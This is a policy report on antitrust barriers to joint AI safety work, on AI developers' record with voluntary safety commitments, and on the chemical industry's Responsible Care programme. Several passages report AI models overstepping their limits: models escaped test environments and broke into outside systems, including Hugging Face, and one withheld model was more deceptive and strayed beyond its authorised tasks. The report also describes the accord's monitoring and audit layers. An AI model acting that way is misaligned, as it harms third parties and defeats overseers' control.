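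The 1978 engineers' case also creates a problem for safeguards that protect people other than customers. A filter that protects customers can count as an improvement in quality, but a filter against terrorist use mainly protects people who aren't customers. The antitrust defence may therefore be weakest for the safeguards with the strongest public justification. One of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubted that agencies may weigh any other kind of benefit against harm to competition, and feared that allowing it for safety would bring many other social goals into antitrust cases.

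Refusing to deal with a developer could be the industry's most effective penalty. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to other companies. If they agreed to cut off any developer that skipped a common test, they would be in much the same position as the gas utilities that refused to supply the burner, though each could normally impose the same condition alone. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that many boycotts are automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something competitors need, and large cloud providers acting together might well meet that requirement.

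### Could developers agree to pause?

The legal risk of a pause depends on how developers arrange it. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until the first has dealt with the danger. It has four versions:

- **Voluntary pausing:** Each developer decides alone, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
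- **A pausing agreement:** The developers sign a contract to stop when a model fails. A court could treat this as a limit on output and condemn it outright.
- **A mutual auditor:** Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them to stop if one fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure still holds back its rivals' products.
- **A legal requirement:** A statute orders the pause, so complying with it doesn't break antitrust law.

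A voluntary pause is legally safest but easiest for a competitor to ignore. A credible pause needs firm promises, notice to the other companies, checks, and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Courts sometimes decline to condemn an arrangement outright when it is unfamiliar, or when a product can't exist without cooperation, as with a sports league. A court might also be more lenient because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that leniency.

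In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed about the pace. Days later, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. By 21 September, plaintiffs had sued, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had coordinated a slowdown that may have harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs will need evidence that the companies made an agreement, because similar public statements don't prove one.

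### How the FMF limits what its members share

Competitors can face antitrust liability merely for exchanging information. If each knows when the others plan to launch a product or what they will charge, all of them can compete less hard without making a deal. Safety work makes such exchanges hard to avoid, because a company that lets a rival test an unreleased model also shows the rival what it plans to release.

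The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) limits the subjects on which its members share information. It spent a year defining the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers before members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The forum's web page *FMF Information-Sharing* lists three categories. The first is weaknesses, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting training data. The second is threats, and a later version of the page gives likely attackers and their methods as examples. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

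None of the categories requires companies to share prices, customers or launch dates. The last category is the most commercially sensitive, since a warning about a dangerous new ability may also reveal a rival's technical progress. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* described a working system for sharing information on AI-related risks to public safety, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Felstead had noted a few months earlier that the public knew very little about how the exchange worked, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge its safety value or its limits.

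Congress has given this kind of exchange firmer protection before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they shared signs of cyberattacks or defences against them. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for frontier AI risks. The draft would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

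### Is antitrust the main limit on self-regulation?

*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, describes antitrust as "the central limiting doctrine" for private governance. It predicts that industry bodies will do much of the near-term work of governing AI in the United States, because Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies. To have real force, these bodies need audits and penalties, including loss of membership or market access, but those powers are also the most likely to injure a competitor. The article recommends transparent procedures, due process and carefully bounded information sharing.

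This argument explains why developers have no joint penalties and no binding agreement to pause, but not why the FMF's members haven't bound themselves to a common reporting template, which would carry little legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

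The government can also remove much of the legal risk. The New York Stock Exchange lost *Silver* in 1963 partly because no agency could review how it treated the two firms. In 1975, the Supreme Court let the exchange's members fix their commission rates because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power over those rates and the agency had actively used it. States can protect private regulators too, but when competitors control a board, the state must actively supervise it. The Court applied that rule in 2015 to a North Carolina dental board that had ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth.

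Informal encouragement from officials doesn't exempt competitors from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly propped up petrol prices, and held that approval from government employees would not have given them immunity. By the same logic, signing the Joint Commitment at the White House doesn't exempt the six companies. A statute could, though giving public powers to a private body raises separate constitutional questions.

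US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's personal view is that people should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for an exemption and new regulation together. He thinks the regulation would protect established companies from challengers. The headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* conveys the same suspicion. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another senior US official was more open and wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. Its headline suggests that the EU's antitrust chief sees competition as a protection against AI's risks. Amodei's case for a waiver instead treats the race between companies as a source of those risks.

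Clearer antitrust guidance has more support than an exemption for AI. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new ones, and later extended the deadline to 21 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November, most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption for AI, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Such a letter could reassure developers about a common test or a shared safeguard, but it wouldn't stop a customer or a rival from suing.

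## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

AI developers have mostly kept their promises to publish a document or set up a procedure, though several did so late. They have been less reliable about promises that could stop a launch, and two leading companies have loosened theirs. The same two also voluntarily held back models in late 2026. Outsiders can see little of what happens inside the companies, so a developer may have kept or broken some promises without anyone else knowing.

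| Promise | Who made it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies in July 2023, eight in September, and Apple a year later | Published reports, rewards for finding flaws, labels on AI-made content |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | Whether a company has a safety framework, and how strict the text is |
| Safety frameworks, since 2023 | Each company separately | Changes to the text, and the test results a company chooses to publish |
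| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Whether a company announces an auditor and a board committee |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Very little |

None of these promises included a penalty for breaking it. A company that breaks one risks bad publicity, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against public statements that mislead consumers. Laws such as California's SB 53 have since required large developers to follow their own frameworks.

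### The 2023 White House commitments

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises to the Biden administration. Before releasing a model, they would have staff and outsiders attack it to find weaknesses. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks, reward people who reported flaws, and help users recognise AI-made audio and images. They would also report publicly on what each significant new model could and couldn't do. The last two promises were to prioritise research on risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

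Anyone can check whether a company published a report, but showing that a company failed to "prioritise" research is much harder because the text did not specify an amount. The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best models of mid-2023, such as GPT-4, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

Four of the signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum within a week of signing, which partly fulfilled their promise to join a body for shared standards. The Forum's members took another twenty months to sign their agreement on sharing information about threats.

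*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric that gave credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average is a poor guide to frontier developers because the signatories also included companies such as Palantir and Salesforce, whose main business is not developing frontier models.

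Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria. The company may have had poor security, or good security that it preferred not to describe to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies making public commitments should also disclose how they meet them, in a form others can verify.

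### The Seoul commitments and the quality of safety frameworks

In Seoul, companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to explain how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below that level. They agreed to publish frameworks covering these commitments before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

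Many companies met the deadline, though several only narrowly. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in the days before the summit or as it opened. xAI released a draft at about the same time, but it applied only to future models. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, but it missed that target and published the finished framework in August. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks included none from IBM or Mistral, which had both signed the commitments.

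Some of the published frameworks also fall short of the strictest part of the promise. METR's survey found that a few of the twelve set no conditions for halting a release, and a few set none for halting development. The Seoul wording, "develop or deploy", arguably lets a company choose which of the two to halt.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, examined the twelve frameworks more closely in December 2025. They used 65 criteria based on practice in other safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Companies generally didn't state in numbers how much risk they would accept, say which model abilities would make them pause development,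 or search systematically for unfamiliar dangers.

These scores measure the quality of the written policies, so a company could score poorly while following its policy perfectly. The benchmark is also demanding, and AI developers never promised to match the risk management of the nuclear or aviation industries. The 52% figure is therefore more useful for a joint standard, since every practice behind it was already in use somewhere.

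The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their conduct as well as their policies. The institute is a campaign group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but a panel of independent experts assigns the grades. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba each received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable AI.

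Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do better than most companies in both the index and the White House study. But both depend largely on what companies disclose, and these three disclose a lot about safety, so the matching results are weaker confirmation than they seem.

### What public evidence can't show

A company can score well on disclosure while its staff believe it is cutting corners. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, to the dismay of some employees. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. It later got the highest score in the White House study. OpenAI had published a good deal about its tests, and a rubric based on published material can't measure how rushed they were.

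In a more serious case, the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026, the day of the Joint Commitment, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to Duball, the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. The emails are only a partial record, selected by whoever leaked them. Still, the public learned of the warnings from the press, months after staff had raised them, and none of the scoring studies could have detected them.

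Outsiders can also miss cases where a developer kept its commitments. A developer might cancel a dangerous experiment or delay a launch by a month and never mention it, because an announcement would reveal its plans to rivals. Outsiders also can't tell how much a promise changed a developer's behavior. Most large developers already tested their models before 2023, so some apparent compliance is probably work they would have done anyway.

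### System cards that came late or never

The promise to report on new models is the easiest to check, because both the launch and the report have public dates. In 2025 three of the leading developers released models without a report.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by calling the first release experimental. Critics thought the card was sparse. In August, sixty British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the company said it was meeting them.

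OpenAI released its research agent, Deep Research, at the start of February 2025 and the system card more than three weeks later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. This is fair if the frontier moves with each new release, since OpenAI already had more capable models. The 2023 White House text, however, defined the frontier by that year's models, and GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4. Whether a reporting rule covers a model can therefore depend on how the rule defines "frontier".

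The clearest lapse was xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, which it did not publish until late August. xAI had described Grok 4 as the most intelligent model in the world, so by its own account the model was at the frontier. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company, which is unusual between competitors. However, xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so it had never specifically promised to report on each major model.

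Most of these reports eventually appeared, but the delay matters because customers were already using the models, and outsiders had no account of the risks during the weeks when a warning would have been most useful. A common standard could fix this with little extra work by requiring the report on the day of release and stating whether a preview or "experimental" version counts as a release.

### When a company rewrites its own promise

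A developer can also avoid breaking a safety framework by changing it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

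Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it replaced the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 policy, the first safety framework from a major developer, had committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 instead has one list of what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It still says it would delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it were ahead of other developers and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

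Anthropic gave several reasons. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Tests were also less conclusive than the company had hoped in 2023, so it often couldn't show that a model was clearly above or below a threshold. Some of the security measures in the older policy were probably beyond any single company without government help. Finally, Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage governments to act, but they had moved slowly.

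In exchange, the company promised more disclosure. It would publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some cases. It later raised its published estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which suggests that it is willing to report unwelcome conclusions.

Critics answered that Anthropic had dropped the promise just as it was becoming hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the emphasis on open risk reporting. But he worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

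Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about the purpose of a promise by one company. The new version is plainly weaker as a limit on what Anthropic does, but a pause by one company may do little to reduce the risk from the whole industry. However, every developer can make that second argument, and if all of them act on it, none will pause.

Suppose three developers each promise to pause if the other two do. All three can pause if they expect each other to, but they can also all carry on without breaking their promises if that is what they expect. To pause together, the companies need checks and assurances, the same features that make a pause risky under antitrust law. Conditional promises therefore need something outside the companies to make them work.

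### Models that companies held back

The best evidence in the developers' favour is that two of them accepted delays in 2026 that no law or joint agreement required.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a close race because of its own tests, so its process for stopping a release was evidently more than a formality. In November the company said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

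OpenAI lost little, though, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new flagship model. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as a failure. People outside the company cannot tell whether other models came close to failing and went on sale anyway.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

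A delay before training addresses risks that a delayed launch doesn't, because a company's staff can use a model, and a thief can steal it, as soon as it exists. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so small largely because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its rivals haven't promised to wait. The forecast depends on uncertain inputs and doesn't measure what Anthropic's staff might achieve with six extra weeks of security work, but it supports Anthropic's argument that one company can't slow the field by much.

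These cases also complicate the criticism of the revised scaling policy. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run, while some companies with halting conditions in their frameworks have never publicly used them. A written promise may therefore be a poor predictor of restraint. But a company that delays voluntarily can stop whenever it chooses, so other companies can't rely on its delays when making their own plans.

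### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed a summer of security failures. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. "Super intelligence" in the accord's name means AI in general, not machines that outperform all humans; it is President Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

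Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives much of the text. Each company is to set up four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
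2. An internal team, with the power to do its job, checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

In 2023 the companies promised to have outsiders attack their models. The third layer goes further by having an outsider check the company's own safety system, and the fourth lets that auditor report to a board committee instead of the managers who run the launch. The committee's independence will vary between companies. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and so has the final say over who sits on the board.

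The accord lacks much of what a common standard would need. It specifies no test that every company must run and no result that should stop a launch, and none of its four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices, so a common standard could still follow. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not among the six signatories.

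The politicians who announced the accord were open about its limits. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called it a statement of principles with voluntary commitments, as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other" because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. The risk to their businesses is plausible, since OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, Duball notes. But companies can't police one another without seeing inside one another's laboratories, and the accord doesn't give them that access. Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to examine such complex models, which is roughly what the third layer asks an auditor to do.

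Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. Basu contrasts Amodei's caution with the reaction of David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. His view is compatible with the accord, in which the signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

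### The deadlines agreed in December 2026

The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The commitments below come from the White House statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The statement lists xAI as SpaceX, another of Musk's companies.

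| Deadline | What each company is to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish, and who sees the results |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the standards must contain |
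| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors look at how well it has followed the accord | What happens if the committee finds a failure, or doesn't meet |

The signatories committed to having "minimum internal standards" in place for their internal controls, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company therefore writes its own standards, though the phrase could easily suggest a shared minimum. One company might have a second AI system watch everything a model does in a test environment, while another might have staff check one session in a hundred, and both could meet the deadline. The result would be six different minimums, and a company could comply by doing only as much as the lowest one requires.

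The schedule makes this harder. Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor may have to sign a contract without knowing what standards it will check against. An auditor that starts early could help a company write better standards, but it would then be judging rules it had helped design.

The controls are supposed to monitor a model's alignment in "critical areas" that nobody has fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). If the companies define these areas separately, they could differ in what they monitor as well as how strictly.

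Reports also differ on how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which fits the accord better. The board review is the softest of the five, since the companies only "will aim" to hold it. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so it is too soon to say whether the companies have kept the accord. The first deadline will be easy to check, since each company has pledged to name an auditor by the new year.

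Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, writes that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum instead of dealing with each one separately. If so, the Forum would be a natural place to compare the six sets of standards and turn their common parts into a shared minimum standard. But neither Nvidia nor xAI was a member in June, and the Forum's guidance isn't binding.

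### The Dumfries House Principles

In the same week, several of these companies made another set of promises in Britain. Two months earlier, King Charles had invited AI developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted ten principles from the talks, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that signed them.

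The companies promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern fairness, prudence, human dignity and environmental protection. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind the companies.

These commitments cover more topics than the American accord, which doesn't mention fairness or the environment, but they are much harder to check. "Transparent by design" could require a 200-page system card on the day of release or a short summary some weeks later. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each defended a late or missing report by arguing that the model didn't need one yet, or at all, and a promise this general allows the same defence.

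## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

In 1989 American chemical manufacturers promised to regulate themselves, much as six AI companies did in 2026. Research suggests their programme, Responsible Care, did nothing to reduce its members' pollution, though it may have prevented accidents. Nuclear power operators seem to have regulated themselves much better, but they had the backing of a powerful regulator.

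### Why rivals agree to common rules

Companies often accept the cost of voluntary rules to protect a reputation they share. When a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies fell too, as Lenox (2003) notes in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry dropped from 30% to 14%. A careful company could do little about its reputation alone, because people who lived more than a few miles from a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies, according to polls cited in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

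Few industries feel this pressure strongly enough to act. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* counted only about seven environmental codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States. Most of the associations with codes represented industries that sell to other businesses, such as chemicals, oil and timber, so the public saw the risks of their work but not the benefits. Drug companies had no such code and no plans for one, although a 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to side effects. Nash attributes this to patients feeling the benefits of medicines themselves. Many people use AI products directly, as they do medicines, so the public may forgive AI developers more than it forgave chemical manufacturers.

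A better reputation for the whole industry also helps companies that did nothing to earn it. The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski suggest a solution in their theory of voluntary programmes as clubs. A club gives its members a benefit that outsiders can't get, usually a label that customers, investors or regulators reward. In exchange, members do more than the law requires. The label is valuable only if outsiders believe that members meet these obligations, so a club needs audits, publicity or penalties to stop members from using the label without doing the work. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does offer its members an exclusive benefit, the confidential exchange of information about threats, but few customers probably choose an AI model because its developer belongs to the Forum.

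Companies may also regulate themselves to prevent a stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, working paper 1998, journal article 2000) models this as a contest in which the public has to spend time and money to get a law passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 15 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 10. The public would gain 5, so it campaigns. If companies first make voluntary improvements worth 6, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign. The public ends up with 6 instead of 5, and the companies avoid the law.

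Both sides gain in this example, but the companies offer only as much as they need to prevent a campaign. If a campaign cost 14, improvements worth just over 1 would be enough. Companies can therefore offer less when the public finds it harder to organise. Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their toxic releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. The theory suggests that an AI company's voluntary commitments can be a real improvement and still fall well short of what a law would have required.

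### Responsible Care and free-riding

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council) made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members accounted for most of the industry's output. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them, on subjects such as preventing pollution, keeping workers safe and dealing with neighbours.

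These were process standards, and they left the results to each company. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by redesigning its factories or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

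Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Some expected companies to join for the good publicity without making the effort to improve. Others thought that chief executives would shame one another into improving, that managers would come to accept new norms, or that weaker companies would learn from stronger ones. King and Lenox tested these ideas on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, using the toxic emissions reports that US law has required from factories since 1987. Their data ran to 1996, so they could compare the years before and after the programme began.

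Their method had four steps:

1. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how dangerous it was. The weight was one divided by the size of spill, in pounds, that triggers an emergency report. A pound of arsenic, with a limit of one pound, therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, so a positive score meant it was dirtier than similar plants.
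3. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight.
4. They compared the yearly improvement of members and non-members, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the company was. To measure the last of these, they asked business students which names or brands they recognised.

Large, well-known companies that specialised in chemicals were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to belong. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

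The evidence that membership slowed companies' improvement is weaker than the evidence that it failed to speed it up. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The data also explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, since emissions tend to fall suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

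The industry's total pollution fell by almost half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members, while members improved at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have done more to improve non-members, by drawing public attention to them. Anyone looking only at the industry's total emissions could easily have concluded that the programme was working.

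Members also varied widely around the average. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized companies in the programme that found a range from "drifters", which merely wrote down what they already did, to "leaders", whose senior managers put substantial resources into the programme. All 16 had become stricter with the distributors that carried their products, so companies were apparently more willing to impose rules on their business partners than on their own factories.

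### More pollution but fewer accidents

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, which makes its effect hard to measure. The programme will look worse than it is if struggling companies join to get help, and better than it is if companies join when they were about to improve anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001.

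An earlier draft of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey, where pressure from local regulators might persuade Dow to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then join too, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. Economists can therefore use conditions at a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from a plant's own reasons for cutting pollution. The method fails if the plants influence one another directly, for instance if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana.

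Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so members lost roughly four years of progress. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found no change on average and an increase only in some of its analyses. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

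The same two economists got a very different result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

Slides on the accident study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran), offer an explanation for the difference. Managers can often prevent accidents through closer attention, which costs little. Responsible Care gave them reasons to do so, since chief executives had to sign the safety reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Workers also want a safe plant, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Cutting pollution usually takes expensive new equipment, and the law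 didn't restrict many of the chemicals involved, so a company might get no return on the expense. Membership helped companies make changes that were already in their financial interest, but it couldn't force them to make unprofitable ones.

The 69.3% figure for accidents is less secure than it looks. Members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that the programme helped because they estimate that members would otherwise have had 4.31, almost four times the rate at other plants. That rate is possible, since more hazardous companies tended to join, but the estimate depends heavily on the statistical correction. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than researchers normally use, and they found no significant effect on fatal accidents. When they matched members with similar non-members,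 the estimated effect fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Even the smaller estimated reduction would be worthwhile. Across the 1,037 plants in the programme, it would mean about seven fewer accidents a year, saving about $180 million at $26 million in property damage per accident.

If the explanation is right, voluntary AI standards should work best where safety also benefits the developer. A company has its own reasons to stop its models from deleting customers' files or leaking its code. Voluntary standards are likely to help least with safeguards against terrorist use, which mainly protect people who aren't customers.

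Responsible Care has changed since these studies. By 2002 the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside checks, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2005 the programme made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme. The poor results for pollution therefore apply to the earlier version, which had no compulsory outside checks and most resembles the FMF today.

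### What the power to expel members changes

A programme that nobody checks may attract the companies that most need to look respectable, a problem economists call adverse selection. In an invented example of how checks affect this, membership costs 2 in fees, and following the code costs a clean company 3 and a dirty one 15. The label is worth 6 to the clean company and 10 to the dirty one, which has more to fear from lawsuits.

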